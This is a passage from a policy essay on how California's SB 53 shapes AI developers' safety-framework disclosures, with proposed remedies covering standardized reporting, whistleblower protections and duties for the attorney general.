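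*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides the most systematic evidence of vagueness. It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Because the scores date from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, they can't show that the law made companies vaguer, but they do show that most frameworks were already imprecise.

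Rules can distort a company's judgement as well as what it writes. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the company might otherwise face a costly pause. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. This probably made its assessments more honest, but it also gave outsiders one fewer commitment to check.

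Bad publicity and larger lawsuits are more plausible reasons for this careful wording than the penalty under SB 53, which is too small to explain much of it.

Saying less doesn't always protect a company in those larger lawsuits, though. The eight states, for example, accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks. Because SB 53 makes specific promises legally risky and consumer protection law can make missing warnings risky too, a developer subject to both has some reason to make few promises about its own conduct but to be frank about what its product gets wrong. That isn't a bad result for someone deciding whether to use the product.

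### Three possible remedies

Lawmakers could require every developer to publish the same facts. If SB 53 required a rating for each type of catastrophic risk, the Astra card would have been incomplete, and nobody would need to argue about what OpenAI had promised. A company would also gain nothing by withholding these facts, since its competitors would have to publish the same information.

A developer could complete every required section without giving useful information, for example by writing "moderate" in every box, and an auditor could still confirm that every box was filled in. Gallagher therefore wants an independent body to write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, shares the worry that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, but this objection is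 weaker against a fixed list of questions than against a pass mark.

SB 53 already bans false statements, but the ban does little about vagueness, because vague statements are rarely false. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might also protect a company that says it misunderstood its own ambiguous rule. The ban becomes much more useful when the law also specifies what a document must contain, because the developer then has to provide that information and can't lie about it.

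Whistleblowers can report problems that outsiders can't see. Before July, only people inside OpenAI could have reported that its test environment was leaking. But Winshell (2025) says in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is eligible for protection and weakened the safeguards. An engineer who noticed strange network traffic might not qualify, because assessing catastrophic risks isn't part of their job. Lawmakers could fix this by covering all staff and contractors.

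These remedies would strengthen the first two links, but the attorney general could still ignore a well-founded complaint. California could require the attorney general to reply publicly within, say, 60 days to any complaint that cites a specific passage in a developer's framework. The Midas Project would then have learned whether the state thought OpenAI had to publish its tiers, and other developers would have known before their next release.
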